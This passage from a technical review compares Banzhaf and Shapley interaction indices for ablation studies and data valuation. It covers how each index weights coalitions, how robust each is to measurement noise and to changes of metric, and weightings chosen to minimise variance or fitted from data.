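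The Banzhaf and Shapley indices differ only in how they weight the dividends of sets of four or more components. In the graded game, each pair has a dividend of −0.1, each triple has +0.6, and the full set has −1.6. Both indices halve the dividends of the two triples that contain a given pair, which brings both to −0.1 + 0.6 = +0.5 before the full set is counted. The Banzhaf index then adds a quarter of the full set's dividend (−0.4), for a total of +0.1, while the Shapley index adds a third of it (−0.533), for a total of −0.033.

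For a dividend of a given size, the two indices never differ by much. The gap is largest for sets with four components beyond the pair, where it is 1/5 − 1/16, or about 14% of the dividend. Large disagreements are possible because the dividends themselves can be huge and have alternating signs. In the 7 of 10 game, each set of seven has a dividend of 1, each set of eight has −7, each set of nine has 28, and the full set has −84. For one pair, the totals over all the sets that contain it are:

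| Size of the sets | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total dividends | 56 | −196 | 224 | −84 | 0 |
| With Banzhaf discounts | 1.75 | −3.06 | 1.75 | −0.33 | 0.109 |
| With Shapley discounts | 9.33 | −28 | 28 | −9.33 | 0 |

The undiscounted sum is the second difference in the intact model. Each score is a small sum of large terms that nearly cancel, so a modest change in the discounts can change its sign.

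How often real models have such high-order effects has to be measured. When a language model answered questions about a source text, the fits by Kang and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the variation to effects of fourth or higher order among parts of the input. They attributed very little to such effects when the input was a short movie review.

### Comparisons on trained models

A short literature search found no study that compares how Banzhaf and Shapley interactions rank pairs for the same real model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* estimates both indices on 54 datasets, with models that include decision trees, language models and image classifiers, but its main results measure how accurately each method estimates each index. For games with up to 25 players, it computes exact scores from all coalitions, so comparing the two rankings would need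 no further runs of the models.

Patel and colleagues calculated the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices for a decision tree that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For a married woman with a master's degree and a capital gain of $5,178, both indices gave education and capital gain a negative interaction. The tree had only three levels, so each prediction depends on at most three features. No set of four features therefore has a dividend, and the two indices must be equal for every pair. Their agreement here is not evidence about models in general.

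Patel and colleagues' experiment with a larger model, a random forest of 50 trees with up to ten levels, gives indirect evidence that the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices disagree. The data record education twice, once as a category and once as a number. For one person, these two features had Shapley interactions of −0.032 and +0.123 with marital status, which sum to 0.091. After the researchers merged the two features, the Shapley interaction was 0.161. A merged feature's Banzhaf interaction with another feature always equals the sum of the original two, so if the indices had agreed on all three scores, the merged feature would have scored 0.091. Unless the gap of 0.070 comes from estimation error, at least one of the three Shapley scores differs from its Banzhaf counterpart by 0.023 or more.

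Baniecki and colleagues compared how well the indices matched words to parts of a combined image. The score is the share of the total absolute interaction that has the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own part of the image and negative between the word and the other parts. With four objects, Shapley interactions scored slightly higher on the version of CLIP that divides an image into 49 patches, but the Banzhaf index scored higher on the version with 196 patches, 0.81 to 0.79. With a single object, the gap was wider, 0.81 to 0.76, but still smaller than the standard deviation of 0.08 across images.

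These results suggest that neither index is consistently better at getting the signs right. They don't show how often the indices agree, since two methods can both be right about 80% of the total while making mistakes on different pairs. The comparison also mixes the effect of the weights with that of the estimation method. The Banzhaf scores used about 2.1 million combinations of masks and the Shapley scores used about 131,000, a choice that made the running times similar.

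Baniecki and colleagues also tested how well scores for one weighting carry over to another. They fitted a quadratic formula to a model's outputs on masks drawn with one keep probability p, then used it to rank the outputs on masks drawn with a different p. The formula fitted at p = 0.7 ranked outputs at p = 0.3 much better than the formula fitted at p = 0.3 ranked those at p = 0.7. The test masked only image patches and words, but if model components behave similarly, pair scores from lightly damaged models may predict the effects of heavy damage more reliably than scores from heavily damaged models predict the effects of light damage.

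*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) hypothesizes that Banzhaf and Shapley values rank the features of tree ensembles in the same order, and notes that the two are known to agree in certain restricted voting systems. The hypothesis can't hold for every possible ensemble, because large enough trees can reproduce any game, including those where the rankings differ. For example, if the effect of the chain that needs all ten components is raised from 1 to 1.1, each of its components has a Shapley value of 0.11, compared with 0.10 for each component of the quorum that needs seven of ten. Their Banzhaf values are 0.002 and 0.164, which reverses the order. The hypothesis might still hold for most trained ensembles, but we could infer little about pairs from it, because the same single-feature scores can occur with very different interactions.

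In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) compared Banzhaf and Shapley values with training examples as the players. Their classifier labels a new point by a vote among the five nearest examples. Banzhaf values were close to zero for most distant examples, while Shapley values were not. When the researchers added randomly labeled examples far from the test points, the Banzhaf values of the original examples stayed the same, but their total Shapley value fell by more than 25%.

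The cause is again the weight on sparse coalitions. A distant example can vote only if the coalition contains fewer than five nearer ones. Few of all possible coalitions meet this condition, but the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, including the smallest. The equivalent in an ablation study would be a component that matters only when nearly everything else is missing. Two such components could have a large Shapley interaction and almost no Banzhaf interaction, while ablating both from the intact model would show no effect.

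## Why equal weights resist worst-case noise

The calculations so far have treated each value of v as exact, but repeated measurements of the same coalition often differ. This noise carries over into every score, and the weights determine how much. The main theoretical argument for equal weights is that they best limit the resulting error.

Wang and Jia (2022) made this argument in *Data Banzhaf* for data valuation, which scores training examples by how much they improve a model. The players are the examples, and a coalition's value is the test accuracy of a model trained only on its examples. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so two runs on the same examples give different accuracies. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) lists retraining noise among the errors that still affect tests of data attribution methods.

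### The safety margin of a ranking

Wang and Jia ask how much error it takes to reverse the order of two players i and j under a semivalue. If their scores are nearly equal, a tiny error can reverse them whatever the weights. To exclude such cases, Wang and Jia require i and j to differ clearly at every context size. For each size from 0 to n − 2, take the average of

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

over all contexts T of that size that contain neither player. The pair is τ-distinguishable if each of these n − 1 averages is at least τ.

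The safety margin is the size of the smallest error that can tie or reverse some τ-distinguishable pair. Wang and Jia measure the size of an error over all 2ⁿ coalitions at once. If v̂ is the measured value function, it is

‖v̂ − v‖ = √( Σ_S (v̂(S) − v(S))² )

They derive these margins:

| Score | Safety margin | With n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (single ablation from the intact model) | τ | τ |
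| Shapley value | τ(n−1) / √( Σ 1/C(n−2, k−1) ), with k from 1 to n−1 | 5.8τ |
| Banzhaf value | τ × 2^(n/2−1) | 16τ |

No semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. To see why, write the gap between the two scores as a weighted sum of the differences above, with weight c_T on context T. An error of a given size closes the gap fastest when it is largest where the weights are largest. The margin is therefore proportional to

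τ × Σ_T c_T / √( Σ_T c_T² )

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most τ times the square root of the number of contexts, and it reaches that limit only when all the c_T are equal. Unequal weights leave a few coalitions in which a small error has a large effect. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on one context, so its ratio is τ. *BANGS* (2024), which presents a method for selecting graph nodes, applies the same proof to a Banzhaf value restricted to small coalitions. The margin is again τ times the square root of the number of contexts, but there are fewer contexts.

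The margins in the table are all too large by a factor of √2. The proof counts each weight c_T once, but the weight applies to two measurements, v(T ∪ {i}) and v(T ∪ {j}). In the simplest case, leave-one-out, the gap between i and j is v(N∖{j}) − v(N∖{i}). Errors of τ/2 in opposite directions close a gap of τ, and together they have a Euclidean norm of τ/√2. With ten players, the correct margins are 0.7τ, 4.1τ and 11.3τ. The comparison between semivalues still holds because the factor is the same for all of them.

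Weights that alternate between a high and a low value as context size increases give the same margin as equal weights, because each c_T is the sum of a semivalue's weights for two neighbouring context sizes. Wang and Jia set these alternating weights aside because there is no natural reason to treat odd and even sizes differently.

A more serious limitation is that the distinguishability condition is strict. In the circuit with the gate C and the backups A and B, compare C with A. When B is present, C is worth 1 more than A, but in the empty context neither has any effect, so the difference is 0. No positive τ satisfies the condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover this ranking, even though C and A have Banzhaf values of 3/4 and 1/4.

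Wang and Jia chose a worst-case measure partly because the distribution of training noise is hard to work out. Even for one-parameter linear regression with a random starting point, they find that the test error has a distribution with no tractable formula. They acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee may be too demanding when the source of the noise is known. This applies to many ablation studies, where researchers can estimate the noise by repeating some of the measurements.

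### How far the scores can move

Wang and Jia also prove a version about the scores themselves. Let φ(v) be the list of all n scores. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖φ(v̂) − φ(v)‖ ≤ L × ‖v̂ − v‖

always holds. A smaller L means that the same error moves the scores less. The Banzhaf value has the smallest constant of all semivalues, and alternating weights don't match it here.

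Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, obtain the same result for methods that explain a model's prediction by removing parts of its input. They also give the constants for other scores:

| Score | Lipschitz constant | With n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | √(n+1) | 3.32 |
| Shapley value | √(2/n) | 0.45 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(n/2−1) | 0.06 |

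The constant for leave-one-out grows with n because every score uses the measurement of the intact model, so a single error in that measurement shifts all n scores.

The Shapley value becomes the most robust choice when scores must be efficient, meaning that they add up to v(N) − v(∅). Lin and colleagues prove this for scores that always lie between a player's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Efficiency limits robustness because efficient scores can't average out errors in v(N) and v(∅), however many other coalitions a researcher measures. Suppose the measured v(N) is too high by 1/√2 and the measured v(∅) is too low by the same amount, an error of size 1. The scores must then add up to √2 more than they should. The smallest change that achieves this raises each score by √2/n and has size √(2/n), which is the Shapley constant.

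Wang and Jia prefer the safety margin for comparing semivalues because the scores can have different scales. If one semivalue gives much smaller scores than another, a small absolute change in its scores may still reorder them.

### Rankings across training seeds

In a 2023 paper, Wang and Jia made the case for Banzhaf values in data valuation with an experiment on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They gave 10% of the images wrong labels. For each method, they drew 50,000 subsets of the images and trained a small image classifier on each subset with five different random seeds. This produced five versions of every score, which differed only because of the seeds.

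| Score | Average rank correlation between seeds |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.856 |

A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Under leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the images in the top half stayed there in all five versions. Random rankings would keep about 6%.

This striking difference doesn't isolate the effect of the weights because, as Wang and Jia note, the results also depend on how they estimated each score. For the Banzhaf values they used maximum sample reuse, in which every subset contributes to the score of every image. Their Shapley estimator adds the images one at a time in random order. One complete order takes 2,000 subsets, so a budget of 50,000 covers about 25 orders, and each Shapley value averages about 25 marginal contributions. If the noise is independent between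 training runs with standard deviation σ, it adds an error of about 0.28σ to each Shapley value and 0.009σ to each Banzhaf value. Leave-one-out, with about 25 repeats per subset, also has an error of about 0.28σ.

The five versions also use the same subsets, so any error from the choice of subsets is the same in every version. This shared error can raise the correlation without making the ranking more accurate. The figure of 0.856 shows that the Banzhaf ranking was reproducible with new seeds, but it is weaker evidence of how close the ranking was to the exact one.

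In a second experiment, Wang and Jia varied the amount of noise by averaging different numbers of training runs for each subset. They compared the rankings with a reference based on 50 runs per subset. On two datasets, with 200 and 500 examples, Banzhaf rankings stayed closest to their reference, and their advantage grew with the noise. Each score again had its own estimator. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) show in *Kernel Banzhaf* that the choice of estimator matters even when the weights stay the same. Their regression method estimated Banzhaf values from noisy measurements more accurately than earlier methods that average random samples.

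### The variance of a pair score

The case for equal weights extends to pairs of components. For random noise it takes only a short variance calculation, with no need for distinguishability or an estimator. Suppose that a researcher measures all 2ⁿ coalitions once, and that each measurement has an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². A pair score is Σ_T w_T times the second difference in context T, where the weights w_T are non-negative and sum to 1. Each second difference uses four coalitions, and no coalition appears in two contexts. The variances therefore add up:

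Var = 4σ² × Σ_T w_T²

Among weights with a fixed sum, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so the Banzhaf interaction index has the lowest variance of any interaction index in this setting. With 2^(n−2) contexts, its standard deviation is 4σ/2^(n/2).

For a keep probability p, Marichal and Mathonet's index draws each of the other components independently, so the sum of squared weights is a product with one factor per component:

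Σ_T w_T² = (p² + (1−p)²)^(n−2)

The factor is 0.5 at p = 1/2, 0.82 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. For systems of 10 and 20 components, the standard deviations of a pair score are:

| Weighting | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.125σ | 0.004σ |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.21σ | 0.05σ |
| p = 0.7 | 0.23σ | 0.01σ |
| Shapley | 0.34σ | 0.15σ |
| Chaining | 0.43σ | 0.21σ |
| p = 0.9 | 0.90σ | 0.34σ |
| Intact model (p = 1) | 2σ | 2σ |

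With ten components, 84% of the noise variance in a Shapley score comes from just two of the 256 contexts, the empty one and the full one, because each has a weight of 1/9. The Shapley index has the same noise variance as an equal average over about 34 contexts, and the index at p = 0.9 has the same noise variance as an equal average over about five.

In Gong and colleagues' data on GPT-2 small, the logit difference varied between samples of prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If errors of that size were independent between coalitions, a pair score for ten heads would have a standard deviation of about 0.01 logits under the Banzhaf index, 0.03 under the Shapley index and 0.2 with one double ablation in the intact model. An interaction of 0.26 logits, the size reported for the backup head L10H2 and the name movers, would be hard to tell from noise with that single double ablation.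 In practice, researchers usually run all coalitions on the same prompts, which makes the errors correlated and changes these figures.

The same calculation applies to larger sets, since every Fourier coefficient has a standard deviation of σ/2^(n/2). Apart from the sign, the Banzhaf index of a set is its coefficient multiplied by 2 once for each member. With ten components, the index therefore has a standard deviation of 0.06σ for a single component, 0.125σ for a pair and 0.25σ for a triple, so higher-order interactions need more precise measurements.

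The ranking of pairs also depends on how the errors in their scores are related. Because the Fourier patterns are orthogonal, independent measurement errors produce uncorrelated errors in the Banzhaf scores of different pairs. For two pairs with no component in common, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.18σ under the Banzhaf index, 0.45σ under the Shapley index and 2.4σ in the intact model.

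A score with low variance can still be unreliable, because equal weights can also shrink the interaction that a researcher wants to detect. The worst-case argument for pairs avoids this problem only by assuming that a pair's average second difference is at least τ at every context size. With ten components, the smallest error that can then bring the pair's score to zero has size 8τ under the Banzhaf index, 2.9τ under the Shapley index and 0.5τ in the intact model. But under that assumption, all size-based weightings give the score the same sign before any noise is added.

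### Is the advantage exponential?

Wang and Jia describe the Banzhaf safety margin as exponentially larger than the margins of the Shapley value and leave-one-out. The formulas support this, but the result depends on measuring the error over all 2ⁿ coalitions at once. For the Banzhaf value, the smallest error that ties two players shifts every coalition containing exactly one of them by τ/2. With ten players there are 512 such coalitions, so the size of the error is τ/2 × √512 ≈ 11.3τ. With 20 players there are 524,288, and the size is about 362τ. The margin is 32 times as large, but the shift in each coalition is still τ/2.

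If there is instead a limit on the error in each coalition, all semivalues are equally robust. When every measurement is off by less than τ/2, each difference v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) changes by less than τ, so the errors can't reverse the order of a τ-distinguishable pair under any weights. For the scores themselves, Lin and colleagues prove that if no coalition's value changes by more than ε, the list of n scores changes by at most 2√n × ε, whether the scores are leave-one-out, Shapley or Banzhaf. Their main theorems, which concern small changes to a model or its input, use this bound, so the Banzhaf value has no advantage there.

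The same holds for pairs. If each measurement is off by at most ε, a second difference is off by at most 4ε, and so is any weighted average of second differences. For every choice of weights, some pattern of errors reaches this limit.

The exponential gap in safety margins therefore comes from allowing the error to concentrate in a few measurements. An opponent who puts the total error of 1,024 measurements into two of them can easily distort leave-one-out, but has little effect on an average that gives every measurement the same small weight. Wang and Jia mention hardware faults, software bugs and deliberate attacks as such cases. Ordinary sampling noise in an ablation study, however, affects all the measurements.

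When noise is random, each additional component halves the variance of a Banzhaf pair score but doubles the number of coalitions to measure. With ten components, measuring every coalition once takes 1,024 runs and gives the score a standard deviation of 0.125σ. A researcher could instead spend those 1,024 runs on a single pair in the intact model, repeating each of the four coalitions 256 times. This would reduce the standard deviation from 2σ to the same 0.125σ.

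Equal weights do better when the researcher wants scores for all 45 pairs, since every score can be computed from the same 1,024 runs. Scoring all 45 pairs in the intact model takes 56 different coalitions, so the same total number of runs allows about 18 for each and gives a standard deviation of 0.47σ. The Banzhaf scores are then about four times as precise, compared with 16 times if each of the 56 coalitions is run only once.

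### When the measure of performance changes

The variance formula covers random errors in v. Rankings can also change because the researcher changes what v measures, and the evidence for equal weights in that case is mixed.

In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) used Banzhaf and Shapley values to rank training examples, first by their effect on accuracy and then by their effect on the F1 score, another common measure for classifiers. The two Banzhaf rankings agreed better than the two Shapley rankings on seven of eight datasets. On one credit dataset, the rank correlation was 0.87 for Banzhaf and −0.47 for Shapley. Shapley did better on the eighth dataset, with 0.67 against 0.40 for Banzhaf. The advantage depends on the subset sizes at which accuracy and F1 agree. On the Titanic passenger data, they agreed most for subsets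 of intermediate size, which get most of the Banzhaf weight.

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, tested several choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way. Banzhaf rankings hardly changed when they treated models trained on very small subsets as untrained, because these subsets have little total weight. But Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when they replaced the mean squared error with its square root, or changed how heavily one kind of mistake counted relative to another.

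In ablation studies, the choice between logits and probabilities raises the same problem. Suppose performance is 1 with neither of two components, 2 with either one and 3.5 with both. The second difference is 3.5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = +0.5, which means synergy. If the researcher takes the logarithm of performance, the second difference becomes −0.13, which means redundancy. Diehl and Wilson point out that leave-one-out rankings of single players survive any rescaling that preserves the order of the values. The example shows that the sign of a pair's interaction may not. The sign changes within a single context and without any noise, so neither different weights nor repeated measurements can prevent it.

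## When another weighting is more reliable

The case for equal weights assumes that every coalition is equally prone to error and that weightings can be compared by their errors alone, regardless of how much of an interaction remains after averaging. Either assumption can fail in an ablation study, and another weighting may then give more reliable scores.

### Noise that changes with the coalition

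Wang and Jia deliberately left the structure of the noise out of their safety margin. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, use a simple model of the noise to work out which weighting suits it. Their players are training examples, but the mathematics also applies to components.

Each component i has two random factors with mean zero: a_i, which applies when the component is ablated, and k_i, which applies when it is kept. The error in the measurement of a coalition is the product of one factor per component. In the circuit with the gate C and the backups A and B, the measurement of {A, C} therefore has the error k_A × a_B × k_C. Factors of different components are independent, and all components share one 2×2 covariance matrix with the entries

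Σ11 = Var(a_i), Σ22 = Var(k_i), Σ12 = Cov(a_i, k_i)

Li and Yu call this Kronecker noise because the covariance matrix of all 2ⁿ measurements is the Kronecker product of n copies of the 2×2 matrix. The three distinct entries of that small matrix therefore describe all the noise. The noise variance for a coalition of s components is Σ11^(n−s) × Σ22^s, so each added component multiplies the variance by Σ22/Σ11.

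Suppose that Σ11 = 1.5, Σ22 = 0.5 and Σ12 = 0. Each additional component kept then reduces the noise variance to a third of its previous value. With ten components, the standard deviation is 243 times as large for the fully ablated model as for the intact one. This case is extreme, but heavily damaged models may well behave more erratically than intact ones.

### The keep probability with the least noise

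Li and Yu look for the weighting that leaves the least uncertainty in the n single-component scores. They measure uncertainty by entropy and assume the worst case, a normal distribution, which has the highest entropy for a given covariance matrix. This entropy rises with the determinant of the scores' covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the errors spread, so they minimize the determinant.

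The candidates are all the semivalues that average over keep probabilities, including Shapley, Banzhaf and the Beta weightings. If Σ12 is smaller than both variances, a single keep probability is optimal:

p* = (Σ11 − Σ12) / (Σ11 + Σ22 − 2Σ12)

This equals 1/2 only if Σ11 = Σ22, so the Banzhaf value is the best choice under this model only when kept and ablated components contribute equally to the noise.

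The formula is easiest to understand from the error in a pair score. For components i and j and keep probability p, the error is

(k_i − a_i) × (k_j − a_j) × Π_m [(1−p) a_m + p k_m]

where m runs over the other components. Only their factors depend on p, and each has the variance

V(p) = Σ11 (1−p)² + Σ22 p² + 2Σ12 p(1−p)

V is smallest when p = p*. (The paper prints the last term with a minus sign, which doesn't fit its formula for p*.) If Σ12 = 0, using p* weights each context in inverse proportion to its noise variance, the standard way to average measurements of unequal precision.

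In the example, p* = 1.5/2 = 0.75. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.75 lowers V from 0.5 to 0.375, which is a factor of 0.75. A pair score in a ten-component system has eight such factors, so its variance is 0.75⁸, or about a tenth, of the Banzhaf index's variance. The next table gives the standard deviation of a pair score under this noise and under equal, independent noise. In both cases, the noise variance averages 1 over the 1,024 coalitions.

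| Weighting | Equal noise | Noise variance falls to a third with each kept component |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf (p = 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| p = 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Shapley | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Intact model (p = 1) | 2 | 0.125 |

With the unequal noise, one double ablation from the intact model is as precise as the Banzhaf average over 256 contexts. The Shapley index is the least precise because it gives a ninth of its weight to the empty context, where the measurements are noisiest.

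Gong and colleagues' data on GPT-2 small suggest a milder imbalance, since the standard deviation rose only from 0.08 to 0.11 after they ablated three name-mover heads. If the variance kept rising by about 24% per ablated head and errors were independent between coalitions, p* would be about 0.55. This estimate is rough because each standard deviation comes from four samples.

Correlated errors can matter more. Running all coalitions on the same prompts tends to make Σ12 positive, which pushes p* further from 1/2. In the example with variances 1.5 and 0.5, raising Σ12 from 0 to 0.4 moves p* from 0.75 to 0.92. But if the two variances are equal, p* stays at 1/2 regardless of the correlation.

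### What the theorem proves about interactions

Li and Yu's main theorem covers the scores of single components. In an appendix, they extend each semivalue to larger sets with the recursive axiom of Grabisch and Roubens and generalize the theorem to any non-empty collection of component sets, such as all 45 pairs among ten components. The index at p* gives the scores in that collection the smallest covariance determinant of all indices that average over keep probabilities. For a collection with only one pair, the determinant is the variance of that pair's score.

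At p*, the errors in the scores of different sets are also uncorrelated. The Banzhaf index has this property when all coalitions have independent errors of equal size, and Li and Yu's result generalizes this fact.

They prove that p* is the unique optimum only for single-component scores with more than three players. It can't be unique for every collection, because when the collection contains all 2ⁿ sets, every weighting gives the same determinant. For a single pair, however, standard least-squares theory gives a stronger result than the theorem. Among all weights that add up to 1, those at p* alone have the lowest variance. If each component has its own covariance matrix, the same argument gives each component its own keep probability, as in Marichal and Mathonet's general index.

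These results concern only the spread of errors, so they don't guarantee the most stable ranking of pairs, which also depends on how far apart the true scores are. Changing p also changes what the score measures, so a researcher who moves to p* for its precision may get a precise estimate of something other than what they set out to measure.

### Tests on training data

Li and Yu first tested their formula on problems with ten training examples, where they could compute exact scores. With artificial Kronecker noise, it predicted the most robust weighting well. For real training noise, they estimated the covariance matrix by training models on 128 chains of growing subsets, with 128 random seeds for each subset. The resulting values of p* were 0.526 and 0.534 on two datasets, and these weightings gave the most consistent rankings and the lowest variance of those tested. Both values are close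 to 1/2, which corresponds to Banzhaf, so the test provides little evidence about how well the formula works when p* is far from 1/2.

In a larger experiment, they ranked training examples from 20 datasets after giving a fifth of the examples wrong labels. Most datasets had 1,000 examples. They calculated each score with ten random seeds and allowed each estimator 400,000 evaluations. Ranking consistency is the average rank correlation over the 45 pairs of seeds. They tried 21 keep probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. These are five of the datasets:

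| Dataset | Most consistent p | Consistency at that p | Banzhaf | Shapley | Best p for finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 | 0.05 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 | 0.05 |

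The most consistent p was below 1/2 on 16 of the 20 datasets, above 1/2 on 3 and equal to 1/2 on 1. On average, the most consistent p improved on the Banzhaf value by 0.09.

Li and Yu picked the best p for each dataset after seeing the results. Because the Banzhaf value was one of the 21 candidates, the winner could not score lower than Banzhaf, and some of the gain is probably luck. On the covertype dataset, the winner scored 0.840 and Banzhaf 0.832, with standard deviations of about 0.03. The gap on the gas dataset is too large to be luck, given standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.019.

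As in Wang and Jia's experiment, the very low Shapley figures are partly due to the estimator, because 400,000 evaluations cover only about 400 complete orderings of 1,000 examples. Comparing different values of p is fairer because nearly all the results were computed with the same kind of estimator.

The experiment also doesn't test the noise formula directly. Rankings become more consistent when the noise shrinks or when the true scores spread out. A single training example usually changes a model more when there are few others, so a low p may have made the rankings more consistent by spreading out the true scores.

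Consistency was a poor guide to usefulness. When Li and Yu flagged the lowest-ranked 20% of examples as mislabelled, the best keep probability p for this task differed from the most consistent p on all 20 datasets. They measured success with the F1 score, which balances the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled against the share of mislabelled examples found. Random flagging would score about 0.2. On 2dplanes, Shapley rankings scored 0.412 and Banzhaf rankings 0.346, although the Banzhaf rankings were far more consistent between seeds. A keep probability of 0.05 scored 0.609.

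### Stable scores near zero

A rule that scored every pair zero would be perfectly stable but useless, so a fair comparison has to consider the size of the interaction as well as the noise.

Suppose a model has ten components. Performance rises by 1 when all the components in a certain set are present, and the other components have no effect. Each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation σ. For a pair inside the set, the next table gives the score divided by its standard deviation, in units of 1/σ, when each coalition the index uses is measured once.

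| Components the mechanism needs | Banzhaf | Shapley | p = 0.9 | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

For a plain synergy between two components, the Banzhaf index is by far the best weighting. When the mechanism needs all ten components, the ranking of the weightings is reversed. The noise in the Banzhaf score is the same in every row, but the score halves with each further component the mechanism needs. For the ten-component mechanism with σ = 0.1, a double ablation from the intact model would give an effect five standard deviations from zero, while the Banzhaf score would be only a third of a standard deviation from zero. Repeated Banzhaf measurements would agree closely, but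 they would all be so near zero that the pair would appear to barely interact.

The table also overstates the Banzhaf index's advantage, because the index uses many more runs. If a researcher uses the same 1,024 runs to test all 45 pairs in the intact model, the last column rises from 0.5 to 2.1. The Banzhaf index is then clearly better only for mechanisms of two or three components, and the two methods perform about equally at four.

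High keep probabilities have the opposite weakness when components back each other up. If any one of three components is enough on its own, two of them have a Banzhaf score of −1/2, which is four standard deviations from zero when σ = 1. Their score in the intact model is exactly zero, so repeating the measurements cannot reveal the interaction.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with training data for a nearest-neighbour classifier. When they duplicated every example, all leave-one-out values became zero because each example's copy could replace it. Most of the non-zero Banzhaf and Shapley values stayed non-zero. But Banzhaf values were also close to zero around a test point surrounded by many examples of its own class. They see this as useful information, since such a point needs no more data. A score near zero can therefore be correct for typical coalitions even when the interaction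 matters in the intact model.

### Stability under a change of metric

How well rankings hold up when the performance measure changes also appears to depend on which coalitions get the most weight. Tamine and colleagues found that Banzhaf rankings agreed best between accuracy and F1 on seven of eight datasets, and they offer a geometric explanation.

Many performance measures for a two-class classifier depend on the share of test cases that it correctly labels positive and the share that it labels positive at all. Each training example has a semivalue for each share, and these two values are its coordinates in a plane. To a first approximation, a performance measure corresponds to a direction in that plane and ranks the examples by how far they lie along it. Switching from accuracy to F1 rotates the direction. If all the points lie on one line through the origin, rotating the direction doesn't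 change the ranking unless it crosses the perpendicular to that line. The points from Banzhaf values came much closer to such a line than the points from Shapley values.

Tamine and colleagues turn this into a robustness score, the average rotation needed before a given number of pairs swap places, scaled so that the maximum is 1. One hundred training examples form 4,950 pairs. For 500 swaps on the credit dataset, Banzhaf scored 0.82 and Shapley scored 0.08. Across eight datasets and three numbers of swaps, Banzhaf had the highest score in 22 of 24 comparisons with Shapley and a Beta weighting that favours small coalitions.

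As on the Titanic data, the advantage depends on the coalition sizes at which the two measures agree. If marginal contributions at different sizes are uncorrelated, the squared weight of each size determines how much agreement at that size counts. On a breast cancer dataset, agreement was high at every size, so the weights made little difference. By the same reasoning, a different keep probability would do better if two measures agreed mainly on small or large coalitions.

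The advantage largely disappeared for log-loss, which depends on the classifier's confidence in each answer as well as the two rates. Banzhaf had the best agreement between its accuracy and log-loss rankings on only three of the eight datasets. On the dataset cpu, the rank correlation was 0.55 for Shapley and −0.53 for Banzhaf, so the Banzhaf order was largely reversed. An ablation study that switches from the share of correct answers to the logit difference similarly moves from counting answers to measuring confidence, so equal weights may do little to keep the ranking stable there.

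### Choosing the weights from data

No weighting is best everywhere, so a researcher could use the data to choose one. Kwon and Zou (2022) do this in *WeightedSHAP* for scores that attribute a model's prediction to its input features. They estimate each feature's average marginal contribution at every coalition size, try several sets of weights, and keep the set that does best on a criterion the user chooses.

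Their example is a linear model with 100 correlated features. To judge a ranking, they add the features from the top down and sum the errors in recovering the model's original prediction. The contribution measured with all other features present carried a strong signal but was the hardest to estimate:

| Weighting | Error in recovering predictions | Estimation error of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full context only | 1.49 | 9.23 |
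| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Chosen from data | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The Shapley value had the smallest estimation error but the worst ranking. The chosen weights had somewhat more estimation error but a much stronger signal. Because Shapley was among the candidates, the chosen weights couldn't do worse than it on the selection criterion, so results on other measures are better evidence. On a fraud dataset, a model given the top 14 features from the chosen weights' ranking reached an AUC of 0.995, where 1 means perfect separation of the two classes, a level never reached with the Shapley ranking.

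On the fraud data, choosing the weights took only 0.18 seconds, while estimating the marginal contributions took 20.7 seconds per prediction. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that its reconstructed coalition values work with any semivalue weights. For pairs of components, a researcher could apply the same weight selection to the average second differences at each context size.

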